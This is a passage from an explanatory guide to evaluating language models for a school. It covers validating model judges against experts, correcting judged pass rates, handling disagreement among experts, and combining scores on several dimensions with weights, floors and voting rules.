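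As a judge, GPT-5.1 had an average agreement of 0.759 with the two groups of physicians, close to the groups' agreement with each other. But it was much stricter, marking 36.9% of the criteria as met, while the physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. Treating its scores as a substitute for physicians' scores would therefore make the models look considerably worse than the physicians judged them to be. Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model, matched the physicians slightly better, at 0.777. After the researchers trained it on physicians' verdicts about other models' answers, it reached 0.826. It then agreed with each group more closely than the groups agreed with each other, perhaps because it had learned the typical verdict of many physicians rather than any one physician's habits.

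### Validating a model judge

These results can't tell the school how well a judge will apply its own criteria to comments on its own pupils' work. It needs to check that for itself:

1. Have experts score a sample of answers from every model being compared, without seeing the models' names or the judge's verdicts.
2. Compare the judge with the experts on each criterion separately.
3. Report two hit rates: the share of good answers that the judge passes and the share of bad answers that it fails.
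4. Have at least two experts score the same answers, and compare the judge's agreement with theirs.
5. Repeat the check after any change to the judge, its instructions or the rubric.

The school should choose the sample before anyone knows how the judge will do on it. Gumus fixed a sample of 52 answers, ranging from low to high scores, and published digital fingerprints of them so that nobody could swap one later. Gumus also decided beforehand that the main judge would be whichever of two candidates had the higher macro-F1 against physicians. The physicians had not started grading when Gumus published the plan in November 2026, so nobody knows yet how well either judge matches them.

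Johnson and colleagues' test of automating their rubrics for images of cultural objects shows why each criterion needs separate results. They generated 50 new images of each of the six objects. The researcher who had led the work on each rubric applied it by hand, and GPT-4o applied it as the judge. Their results matched on 78% to 88% of images, depending on the object.

Agreement on the 48 individual criteria varied much more. It was 98% on whether a cane was white, but only 39% on whether braille cells had a valid arrangement of dots. It was above 80% for 44% of the criteria and below 50%, worse than chance, for 10%. Agreement was lowest on shapes, arrangements and materials, many of which participants considered especially important. The judge was an old model, and a current one might do better. But the same problem could occur at the school, where a judge might reliably detect whether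 a comment mentions the pupil's idea but be very poor at assessing whether the explanation builds on it.

The two hit rates matter because a judge can make opposite mistakes that call for opposite remedies. Three of the objects illustrate this:

| Object | People passed | Judge passed | Raw agreement | Hit rate on good images | Hit rate on bad images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 84% | 83% |
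| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 65% | 83% |
| Pallanguzhi board | 18% | 12% | 78% | 22% | 90% |

For the braille notetaker, the judge passed more than twice as many images as the researcher did. The hit rates explain the gap. The judge passed 65% of the 8% that were good and, by mistake, 17% of the 92% that were bad:

0.08 × 0.65 + 0.92 × 0.17 = 0.21

That matches the observed 20% apart from rounding. Bad images were so common that, even with a modest error rate on them, about three quarters of the images the judge passed were bad. The judge's agreement of 82% was lower than the 92% it would have scored by failing every image.

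The Pallanguzhi board shows how errors can cancel out in the pass rate and go unnoticed. The pass rates of 18% and 12% look fairly close, but the judge recognised only about a fifth of the good images, and about two thirds of the images it passed were bad.

Johnson and colleagues suggest clarifying or relaxing the criterion when a judge rejects good answers, and making it stricter or more detailed when the judge accepts bad ones. Because the school will have tailored the new wording to those answers, it should then test the judge on new ones. It should also calculate separate hit rates for comments to pupils who write in a second language, because judges can be less reliable across languages.

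A new judge can change the result even if it nearly always agrees with the old one. Gumus had two judges from different model families score the same answers from four agents, and they agreed on 94% of 8,047 decisions. Most of the disagreement came from one criterion, a four-point penalty for citing an irrelevant source. In a subset of 169 answers, one judge applied the penalty to 1% and the other to 43%. The first judge's scores were too close to rank any agent above another, while the second judge's scores separated three pairs of agents. Without the penalty, neither judge's scores separated any pair.

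Gumus also cites a benchmark of health conversations with adolescents in which changing the judge shifted pass rates by 9 to 22 percentage points for three of four models. The school should therefore record the exact version of its judge and use that version for A, B and C.

### Correcting the judge's pass rate

The calculation for the braille notetaker also works backwards. If the school knows the judge's pass rate and both hit rates, it can estimate the pass rate that experts would have given:

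corrected pass rate = (judge's pass rate + hit rate on bad answers − 1) ÷ (hit rate on good answers + hit rate on bad answers − 1)

The formula comes from a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is using an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the formula for model judges.

*Does the Citation Matter?* used this correction on a classifier that checked whether web pages supported the statements citing them. The classifier labelled 47.1% of statements as supported. People also checked a sample of 100 statements. The classifier agreed with them on 51 of the 67 they judged supported (76%) and 30 of the 33 they judged unsupported (91%). The corrected share is therefore (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) ÷ (0.761 + 0.909 − 1), or 56.7%. This is almost ten percentage points higher, but with only 100 human verdicts the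 95% confidence interval is 45.3% to 68.6%.

The most common problem is small samples. The braille notetaker's hit rate of 65% is based on about four good images, so one different verdict could change it greatly. The formula then magnifies such errors because it divides by a number less than 1. For the notetaker, that number is 0.65 + 0.83 − 1 = 0.48, so an error of one percentage point in the judge's pass rate becomes an error of about two points in the corrected figure. If the two hit rates add up to 1, the judge passes good and bad answers equally often, and its verdicts can't be used to estimate the true pass rate.

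In an example from Lee and colleagues, a confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points requires about 200 human verdicts. The model judge in this example correctly passes 90% of good answers, correctly fails 70% of bad ones, and passes 30% of answers overall. This is a favorable case, because the corrected rate is close to zero and the interval can't extend below zero. If the same judge passed 70% of answers, their formula would give an interval of about 17 points from 200 verdicts split evenly between good and bad answers.

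After collecting that many human verdicts, the school might do better to use them directly, without the judge. Lee and colleagues calculated that a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers must be right at least 85% of the time before the corrected result can be more precise than the experts' own average. That threshold is for the most favourable case, in which half the answers are good. On a set of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On a different benchmark, even the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

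A more dangerous problem arises when the school compares models. The formula allows the models to differ in how many good answers they give, but it works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on both models' answers. Fiedler (2026) tested this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. A correction that used one set of hit rates for both models increased the error. It put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval of 19 to 49 points that excluded the true difference.

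The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, but it did better with Qwen's. Using separate hit rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ was the most successful of Fiedler's methods. It starts with the experts' average score on a sample of one model's answers, then adjusts that average according to how the judge's scores on the sample differ from its scores on all the answers. If the judge is poor, the adjustment gets little weight. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points instead of 5.

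The shared correction can mislead without obvious warning signs. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied and the judge's quality did not differ clearly between them, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie. Fiedler advises reporting the judge's hit rates for each model with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when the rates are low or differ.

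The school therefore needs teachers to score some answers from each of A, B and C. If a judge's hit rates on a criterion add up to little more than 1, the teachers should score that criterion themselves on as many answers as they can manage. Even when the hit rates are higher, the correction can show that the judge passed too many comments, but not which ones.

### When the experts disagree

All these checks treat the experts' verdict as the truth, but experts often disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians from HealthBench. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, each of which was one criterion applied to one answer. Since 77% of all verdicts were "met", they would have agreed on about 65% of cases by chance, so their kappa was only about 0.36.

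Differences in strictness between physicians explain little of their disagreement. The identity of the physician explained only 2.4% of the variation in the verdicts, and leaving out the votes of seven physicians who graded unusually lowered the rate of disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points. The criterion explained 15.8% of the variation, and neither factor explained the remaining 81.8%.

The 81.8% residual includes ordinary differences between good and bad answers as well as disagreement about the same answer, because the analysis had no separate term for the answer being graded. When Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed the splits between physicians directly, the criterion explained between 3.6% and 6.9% of the variation, depending on the method. The physicians' apparent specialties did not help explain the splits, and software that compared the texts of the cases could not predict them.

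Missing information was one of the few factors that affected how often graders disagreed. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled the kinds of uncertainty in some of the conversations. Graders split on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and on 13.4% of cases where the medical evidence was uncertain. Where the conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, they split on 28.0%, and the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as with no uncertainty. Physicians can evidently agree on how to grade an answer about an open medical question if the conversation is clearly worded and gives enough context.

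Even so, these labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Some of the rest may arise because the same physician would grade a case differently on another occasion, which the study could not measure because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists who re-examined abnormal breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. The school could check for this kind of inconsistency by giving teachers some of the same comments again a few weeks later.

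The right response to a split depends on its cause, so the school should first ask the scorers to explain their verdicts.

| Response | When it is right | Example at the school |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify the item or criterion | Scorers lacked information or read the wording differently | One teacher assumed that the pupil was 12, the other 16 |
| Add raters | Scorers make occasional slips or the answer is borderline, and the result is close | Two models are nearly level on pedagogical alignment |
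| Take the majority | The question has a right answer, and at least three qualified people have scored it | Whether a comment's chemistry is correct |
| Report groups separately | People in different roles consistently see different things | Pupils find a comment discouraging that teachers call rigorous |
| Keep the distribution | Informed people still disagree after discussion | Whether feedback should stop at a hint |

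Clarifying usually comes first, because it takes little effort and makes the other responses work better. The school may only need to show scorers the original question, the marking scheme and the pupil's year group. Some items, however, omit information on purpose to test whether the model will ask for it. Adding the missing facts would remove that test, so it is better to leave these items unchanged and state in the criterion what a good answer should ask.

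Extra raters help when their mistakes are independent. If three teachers are each right 80% of the time and don't share misconceptions, their majority verdict will be right about 90% of the time. When teachers disagree because they hold different views of teaching, adding more teachers measures the split more precisely but doesn't resolve it. Extra models on a jury also help when their mistakes are independent, but models may share blind spots even if they come from different developers.

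A majority also requires at least three people. In the HealthBench data, 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders, so most splits were one against one. Breaking such ties with a third opinion makes sense for chemistry, but for the choice between hints and full explanations, it would make school policy depend on the preference of whoever happened to be third.

Separate results for each group are worth reporting when the difference would affect a decision. In *ClinConsensus*, the first group of physicians were mostly still in training and the second were mostly more senior. They marked similar shares of the criteria as passed, 51.0% and 54.3%, even though they often disagreed about particular answers, so separate totals would have been of little use to a buyer. Pupils and teachers at the school might differ much more about which comments are discouraging, in which case a single average would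 describe neither group.

Keeping the distribution means publishing how the verdicts split. The two teachers in the earlier example agreed on passing 82.5% of the comments and failing 2.5%, and disagreed on the remaining 15%. With these figures, a reader can see that a five-point lead for one model might depend on whose verdicts count. Dropping a contested criterion from the rubric, as Johnson and colleagues did, removes that warning.

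Checks on a model judge should also report results on agreed and split cases separately, as Borgohain and Mariathas suggest. A judge that contradicts two teachers who agree has probably made a mistake, but when the teachers disagree, it has only sided with one of them. If it nearly always sides the same way, for example by passing comments that give away the full explanation, its scores settle a question of teaching policy that the school has not decided.

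## Combining the dimensions into a decision

The school now has a profile of each model. The scores run from 0 to 100 and, like its other figures, are illustrative.

| | Adherence | Pedagogical alignment | Epistemic honesty | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 80 | 50 |
| Model B | 80 | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Model C | 75 | 70 | 75 | 90 |

Model A follows the marking scheme best and guesses least, model B gives the best feedback, and model C is the cheapest and fastest. The school still has to decide how much each advantage matters.

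### Five ways to use the scores

The school could keep the scores in each profile separate and let a committee discuss them. Shrivastava and Aoyagui favour separate scores because these make the trade-offs between models explicit. Discussion works well for three models and four dimensions, but with twenty models each member may look only at the dimension they care about. The committee also has to pick a model, and nobody else can check its reasons unless it writes them down.

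Another option is to discard any model that another model outscores on every dimension. Suppose a fourth model, D, scored 70, 65, 72 and 10. C scores higher on every dimension, so no set of weights could put D first. This step requires no judgement about which dimensions matter most, but it often removes few models. A, B and C all remain because each is best on at least one dimension, which becomes more likely as dimensions are added. The school should also check that it hasn't left out a dimension on which D would score highest, such as the privacy of pupils' work.

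A floor, or minimum score, of 70 for honesty would remove B. The school might want one because it thinks a lower bill does not compensate for false facts in lessons. But a floor of 70 rejects a model that scores 69 and keeps one that scores 70, so the school needs a reason for the number it picks, such as how many wrong answers teachers could realistically catch. It should pick the number before anyone sees the scores. In this case, any honesty floor above 60 and up to 75 would have the same effect, removing B and keeping the other two.

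The evidence behind a floor matters more. B's honesty score comes from only 25 questions, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 41 to 79. The school should test B on more questions before rejecting it. The scoring formula also matters, since a floor on wrong answers per 100 questions could not have separated A from B.

Each additional floor can also rule out more models. If the exams office required at least 80 for adherence and the teachers required at least 65 for pedagogical alignment, the three floors together would reject all three models. The school may be right to buy nothing, but it should make that decision deliberately.

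Ranking the dimensions by priority is stricter still. The school would choose the best model on the most important dimension and use the next dimension only to break ties. If honesty came first, A would win with 80, even though C scores only five points lower on honesty and 40 points higher on efficiency. The school could soften the rule by treating any score within five points of the best as a tie. A and C would then tie on honesty, and C would win if pedagogical alignment came next.

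Finally, a weighted mean lets strengths compensate for weaknesses at a stated rate:

overall score = sum of (weight × score) over all dimensions, where the weights add up to 1

In a weighted mean with weights of 0.40 on adherence and 0.05 on efficiency, one point of adherence counts as much as eight points of efficiency. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) questions whether success on one task should make up for failure on another. The school can combine minimum scores with weights by first excluding models that miss a minimum, then taking a weighted mean of each remaining model's scores.

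### Finding the weights

Asking teachers "How important is efficiency, from 0 to 10?" gives weights that mean very little, because the answer should depend on how much the models differ in efficiency. Honesty may be the most important quality a teaching assistant can have, but it would not affect the choice if all three models scored 80 on it.

Decision analysts use a better method called swing weighting. The teachers imagine a model with the worst score on every dimension, here 75, 60, 60 and 50. They choose the dimension they would most like to raise to the best available score, and give that improvement a value of 100. They then value the other improvements in comparison. Dividing each value by the size of the improvement gives a value per point, and dividing that by the total of all four values per point gives the weight. Suppose the teachers' average answers are these:

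| Dimension | Improvement | Value | Value per point | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence | 75 to 90 | 75 | 5 | 0.40 |
| Pedagogical alignment | 60 to 80 | 100 | 5 | 0.40 |
| Epistemic honesty | 60 to 80 | 37.5 | 1.875 | 0.15 |
| Efficiency | 50 to 90 | 25 | 0.625 | 0.05 |

Adherence and pedagogical alignment get the same weight even though the teachers value the improvements differently, because the improvement in adherence is smaller.

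The teachers need to know what each improvement means in practice, so the school should express a rise in efficiency from 50 to 90 in money and minutes, and a rise in honesty from 60 to 80 as a fall in the guessing rate from 40% to 20%. The school can then test the weights by asking the teachers whether they would give up five points of adherence for the whole improvement in efficiency, as these weights imply (5 × 0.40 = 40 × 0.05). If they find that exchange absurd, the weights need to change.

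### How the choice of rule changes the winner

The exams office answers the same questions and gets weights of 0.50 for adherence, 0.10 for pedagogical alignment, 0.35 for honesty and 0.05 for efficiency. All three models can win, depending on the rule:

| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 70 | 72.5 | 77.5 | C |
| Teachers' weights | 74.5 | 76.5 | 73.75 | B |
| Exams office's weights | 81.5 | 72.5 | 75.25 | A |
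| Teachers' weights, honesty floor of 70 | 74.5 | out | 73.75 | A |
| The same, with efficiency stretched to 0–100 | 72 | out | 74.25 | C |

Choosing equal weights is also a value judgement, because it makes a point of efficiency worth as much as a point of honesty, which neither group believes. Equal weights favour C largely because the models differ most in efficiency.

The school could also average the two groups' weights. If both groups have an equal say, A wins with 78, and B and C tie on 74.5. B wins only if the exams office's weights count for less than about 18% of the average. C does not win under any mixture of the two groups' weights, so their disagreement is about A and B.

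In the last row of the table, each dimension is rescaled so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 100. Evaluators often do this because prices, seconds and percentages are in different units. On efficiency, A's 50 becomes 0 and C's 90 becomes 100, so the gap between them grows from 40 points to 100. Because the weight stays at 0.05, efficiency now counts for two and a half times as much as the teachers intended, which is enough to put C ahead of A.

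Swing weighting prevents this mistake if the school recalculates the weights. The teachers valued the whole improvement in efficiency at 25, regardless of the scale used to measure it. Spreading that value over 100 points instead of 40 gives a weight of about 0.02, and A stays ahead.

Stretching can also make the result depend on a model nobody would buy. If the school includes D, which has an efficiency score of 10, before it stretches the scale, A's efficiency becomes 50 instead of 0 and C's stays at 100. A then beats C by 74.5 to 74.25. The school can avoid this by fixing the ends of the scale independently of the candidates, for example by scoring the highest price it could afford as 0 and a free service as 100.

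### Treating dimensions as voters

If the school can't agree on comparable scales, it could use only the order of the models on each dimension and ignore the size of the gaps. Each dimension's ranking is then like a voter's ballot. This connects evaluation to social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can always meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, apply the theorem to benchmarks with at least two metrics and three models. In their setting, the conditions are:

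- The method must accept any combination of rankings that the metrics might produce.
- It must produce a complete and consistent order. If A is above B and B is above C, then A must be above C.
- If every metric puts one model above another, the overall ranking must do so too.
- No single metric may always decide the result.
- The order of two models must depend only on how the metrics rank those two, so adding or removing a third model can't reverse it.

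The most obvious method is majority voting, which puts one model above another if more metrics prefer it. This meets every condition except consistency. Gordienko and colleagues found a failure in HELM's results on formal logic, using three models that are now old:

| | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

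Shorter times and shorter answers count as better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Whichever model an organisation picks, another model beats it on two of the three metrics.

Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects in this test. But they counted a subject if they found even one cycle after trying every set of three metrics from a list of six and every set of three models with complete results. Cycles were less common when they checked particular selections of models. With accuracy, time and length as the metrics, majority voting gave a consistent order in 3,825 of 4,731 cases, or 81%.

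Averaging each model's rank across the metrics always avoids cycles, but the order of two models can then depend on a third. In Gordienko and colleagues' results for world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked third of 15 models. When they added Llama 2, Claude fell to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15 models but faster than Claude, so Claude dropped one place in the ranking by time. They found at least one such reversal in 44 of the 57 subjects when they added one model to the 15 most accurate.

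### When a majority ranking works

Arrow's theorem covers every possible combination of rankings, but real metrics often follow patterns. Gordienko and colleagues identify three patterns that guarantee a consistent majority ranking, though the first two do so only when the number of metrics is odd.

In the first pattern, called single-peaked, an evaluator can arrange the models along a line, for example from small to large, so that each metric has one peak and ranks models lower the further they are from it in either direction. In the second, called group-separable, an evaluator can split any set of models into two groups so that each metric ranks every model in one group above every model in the other, though the higher group may differ between metrics. In the third, any two metrics order at most one pair of models differently.

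These patterns are most common when the metrics measure nearly the same thing. With three accuracy metrics, 99.98% of cases were single-peaked. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, only 40% were single-peaked, although majority voting still gave a consistent order in 81%. The guarantees are therefore weakest for choices like the school's, where the dimensions are meant to differ.

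If none of the patterns holds, Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking whether the majority ranking is still consistent. If it isn't, the evaluator can look for one model that beats every other. If there is none, the evaluator can take the smallest group of models that all beat every model outside it, and choose among them by the priorities of the application. Gordienko and colleagues tried this procedure on 80 datasets used to compare seven older machine-learning methods on accuracy and computing time. Only four datasets fitted one of the patterns, but 40 gave a consistent ranking and another 21 had a method that beat all the others. On 18 of the remaining 19, the procedure shortened the list of methods to choose from.

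A consistent majority ranking can still be a poor guide because it ignores the size of the gaps between models. In one of Gordienko and colleagues' examples, which uses questions about human ageing, an earlier version of GPT-4 beats both a later version and GPT-3.5 on two of three metrics. Both wins depend on answer length, where the differences are less than 0.03 bytes per answer. Few users would care about differences that small, but a majority ranking gives each of them as much weight as a gap of seven percentage points in accuracy.

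For the school, majority voting produces no winner because every pair of models ties two to two. All three models also have the same average rank. Dropping one dimension breaks the ties, but A wins if either efficiency or pedagogical alignment is dropped, B wins if honesty is dropped, and C wins if adherence is dropped.

Gordienko and colleagues also allow metrics to be weighted by counting a metric's ranking several times. The teachers' weights would give adherence and pedagogical alignment eight votes each, honesty three and efficiency one. A would then beat both B and C by 11 votes to 9, even though B has the highest weighted mean. This happens because B's 20-point lead over A on pedagogical alignment counts the same as A's 10-point lead over B on adherence.

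### Why scores need comparable scales

Arrow's theorem does not apply to a weighted mean, because the mean uses the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. If the scales are fixed, adding a model leaves the others' scores unchanged. Rofin and colleagues tested this on GLUE, an older benchmark, by starting with two randomly chosen systems and adding others one at a time. The order of the first two never changed with the ordinary mean, but it changed about eight times per run on average with a method equivalent to averaging ranks.

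But the size of a gap helps only if the evaluator can compare it with gaps on other dimensions. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds if each voter has a numerical scale but nobody can compare one voter's units with another's. In the school's case, A leads C by 15 points on adherence and trails it by 40 on efficiency, but the school can't weigh these gaps against each other until someone decides how many points of efficiency are worth one of adherence. Rofin and colleagues describe an earlier system that uses economists' marginal rate of substitution, which is the amount of one good a person would give up for more of another. The teachers' weights also set how much of one dimension to trade for another. They are a judgement about teaching and money, so another school could reasonably use different ones.

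### The ARIA pilot and the worst branch

NIST tried a different way of combining results in its ARIA programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. Each application did one or more of three tasks: discussing television series without giving away the plot, planning meals, and planning travel.

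The pilot tested the applications at three levels. In model testing, they received fixed prompts, such as a request for a hamburger recipe for someone with coeliac disease. In red teaming, people tried to make them break their rules, for example by getting the meal planner to include a forbidden ingredient. In field testing, people used them for their own purposes. Seven annotators labelled 508 dialogues, and the red teamers and field testers also filled in questionnaires.

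NIST combined the results in a measurement tree. At the bottom are individual labels and questionnaire answers, converted to a scale on which 0 is the lowest risk and 10 the highest. Each level above summarises the one below, so a reader can trace the overall score back to its causes. NIST (2025) gives these scores for the meal planner, which it calls application C:

| | Annotators' labels | Testers' answers | Combined |
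|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 6.30 | none | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 3.74 | 3.05 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 3.56 | 2.03 | 2.80 |
| Overall | | | 6.30 |

For red teaming and field testing, the combined score is the average of the two columns, apart from rounding. The overall score is the highest, and therefore worst, of the three combined scores; averaging them would have given 4.16. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) confirms that the pilot used the maximum for the overall score and mostly means at the levels below, with medians for some of the field-testing results.

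Taking the worst branch's score prevents good results in one kind of testing from hiding bad results in another, but it also makes the overall score depend on that branch even if its evidence is weak. Greenberg and colleagues point out that the meal planner's high score came from small samples. Chance can raise or lower any branch's score, and a rule that picks the highest will tend to pick one that chance has raised. People who used the application for their own meals rated it much better. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that these users may have missed problems the annotators noticed, that the application may have struggled with scripted prompts, or that the prompts may not have resembled real use.

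Using medians instead of means also raised the overall score. Field testers of the television application gave average risk ratings of 5.00 on three questions, 1.67 on one and 0 on another. The median of these ratings is 5.00, which led to an overall score of 4.29. With the mean, 3.33, field testing would no longer have been the worst branch, and the overall score would have been 3.55.

NIST warns against comparing the applications' scores, because the applications did different tasks. Greenberg and colleagues add that the trees do not yet account for uncertainty. They also define a cautious way to compare two trees, ranking one above the other only if the first is at least as good at every point. This method resembles discarding models beaten on every dimension, and it would leave A, B and C unranked. NIST plans to explore weighting the individual indicators. In September 2026, it published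 a planning manual for evaluations of this kind.

### Testing whether the choice holds

Many choices can affect the result, so the school should repeat the calculation with different ones. It can drop each dimension in turn, change the weights and try another rule. Two leaderboards show how much the result can vary.

*Position: Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims* (Gilda and Gilda, 2026) ranked 22 models by their worst score on five HELM tests instead of their mean, and the order changed a great deal. One model moved by eight places. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from fifth to twelfth because it scored only 0.28 on a difficult mathematics test. On a larger HELM leaderboard, with 54 models and ten tests, one model moved by 21 places and the two rankings had no models in common in their top fives.

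Part of this difference comes from the scales. The larger leaderboard includes a translation test scored with BLEU, a word-overlap metric that gives even good translations low scores. Strong models consistently scored lowest on this test, at about 0.26, so ranking models by their worst score was close to ranking them by translation alone. Comparable scales are therefore as necessary for ranking by worst score as for ranking by weighted mean.

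Gilda and Gilda recommend the rule mainly where failure on one dimension undermines the others. For example, a clear and fluent answer is useless if it is false. Where failures are independent, they accept rules that let strengths count. A slow model can still give honest feedback that teaches well, so the school has little reason to let efficiency alone decide. If efficiency did decide, C would win with a worst score of 70, against 60 for B and 50 for A.

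*FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how 13 models use software tools to answer financial questions, and its overall score is the mean of nine metrics. The ranking barely changed when Cao and colleagues left out each metric in turn, changed the balance between metrics computed by software and those scored by a model judge, or replaced the mean with the median. Each change reversed at most one pair of neighbouring models, and the same three stayed at the top.

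The ranking was stable partly because the leading models were generally strong on most of the metrics, and removing one of nine equally weighted metrics changes little. But ranking models by their worst score, which Cao and colleagues did not try, would have moved GPT-5.4 from third place to first. Its lowest score is 0.578 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.530 for both Claude models above it.

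The table below shows the same kind of test for the school. Every row starts from the teachers' weights, and the last column also applies the honesty floor of 70.

| Change | Winner without the floor | Winner with the floor |
|---|---|---|
| None | B | A |
| Drop adherence | B | C |
| Drop pedagogical alignment | A | A |
| Drop honesty from the mean | B | A and C tie |
| Drop efficiency | B | A |
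| Raise efficiency's weight to 0.10 | B | C |
| Use the worst score | C | C |
| Use weighted votes | A | A |

Without the floor, B wins five of the eight versions. With it, A and C are very close. Dropping honesty from the mean makes them tie, which matters because some teachers may feel that a model that has passed the floor deserves no further credit for honesty. The weight on efficiency matters even more. If the other weights keep their proportions, C overtakes A once efficiency's weight rises from 0.05 to about 0.07. Under the exams office's weights, efficiency's weight would have to reach about 0.18.

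The scores may also be slightly wrong. Gordienko and colleagues tested this by repeatedly drawing new samples from the same questions and recalculating accuracy, time and length. When the original majority ranking was consistent, the winner stayed the same in 87% of samples on average, and the whole ranking in 76%. Changes in the lower places matter little to an organisation that needs only one model. The school can resample its own items in the same way and count how often A, B and C each win.

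These tests narrow the argument to two questions. The first is whether the honesty floor is justified, since B would be a strong candidate without it. The school should answer this by considering what happens when a teacher repeats a wrong answer in class, and by testing B on more questions to see whether it really falls below the floor. The second is how much the difference in price and speed between A and C is worth.

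If the floor stands and further questions confirm B's score, the school's best choice is A. A scores higher than C under both groups' weights, clearly with the exams office's and by less than a point with the teachers'. C should remain the runner-up, and the bursar could reasonably ask the school to reconsider by showing what the savings would pay for. The school should record the weights, the floor and who set them, and keep the full profile. A has the lowest score for pedagogical alignment, so teachers will need to check its comments more carefully than its marks.

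## Checking that the scores mean what they claim

The school's case for model A relies on scores such as its 90 for adherence, but nobody has yet checked that these scores measure the dimensions they are named after. A team can check this in six ways, listed roughly in order of cost. Most of the technical names in the middle column come from the seven kinds of validity that Wallach and colleagues describe.

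| Check | Technical name | What failure would look like at the school |
|---|---|---|
| Experts confirm that the rubric covers the dimension | Face and content validity | A special-needs teacher notices that no criterion asks whether the pupil could read the comment |
| Repeated runs give the same score | Reliability | Model A scores 60 on Monday and 70 on Tuesday with the same items |
| Two instruments for one dimension agree | Convergent validity | Teachers comparing comments in pairs prefer the ones that failed the rubric |
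| Instruments for different dimensions agree less | Discriminant validity | Ratings for clarity and accuracy always rise and fall together |
| Scores predict what happens in use | Predictive and hypothesis validity | Pupils learn no more from comments that passed than from comments that failed |
| The result could change a decision | Usefulness | The school would buy model A whatever it scored |

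The remaining kind, consequential validity, is about the effects of measuring. For example, teachers who hear that model A scored 90 for adherence may stop checking the marks it gives.

There is no agreed amount of evidence that makes a score valid. Wallach and colleagues want more evidence when the stakes are higher, and new checks whenever an instrument is used in a new setting. For example, a rubric that worked for short science answers might not work for history essays.

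### What benchmark developers leave out

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks to see how well developers had supported their claims. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024, and searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 papers. GPT-4o mini screened out the clearly irrelevant ones, and 29 experts read the remaining 522 and kept 445. The experts answered 21 questions about each benchmark, covering what it was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims its developers made.

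About 22% of the papers did not define what they were measuring. Nearly half of the definitions given concerned a contested idea, such as harmlessness. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results. About 53% offered some evidence of validity, and 31% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting.

These percentages are approximate because the experts' judgements varied. When a second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, agreement corrected for chance was only 0.52. The review also missed benchmarks that companies or specialist journals had published elsewhere.

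Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist with eight headings:

1. Define what the benchmark measures and what it leaves out, and score any separate parts separately.
2. Measure nothing else. For example, check that models are not losing points over the output format.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task, not just the ones that are easy to get.
4. Explain the limits of any data taken from older tests.
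5. Test for leaked items and keep some items private.
6. Report sample sizes and uncertainty, and compare models statistically.
7. Analyse the errors.
8. Justify the claim that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure.

They tried the checklist on GSM8K, a well-known set of school maths problems. They judged GSM8K generally valid as a test of that subject, but found no error analysis and warned against using the results to make claims about reasoning in general.

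Error analysis takes the school little time, since someone only has to read about 30 failed comments. If most of model A's failures on pedagogical alignment were comments that a word limit had cut short, its score of 60 would reflect comment length more than teaching.

### Coverage and repeatability

People who did not write the rubric should check its coverage. Heads of department can compare the criteria with the working definition, and someone comfortable with spreadsheets should recalculate a few scores by hand. Wallach and colleagues give the example of a software bug that leaves one criterion out of the total, which expertise in teaching would not reveal.

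Repeating the scoring shows how much of a result is noise. It comes early in the order because noise limits every later check:

highest possible correlation between two instruments = √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that is not random error. If two instruments have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, their correlation will average at most about 0.65, even if they measure exactly the same thing.

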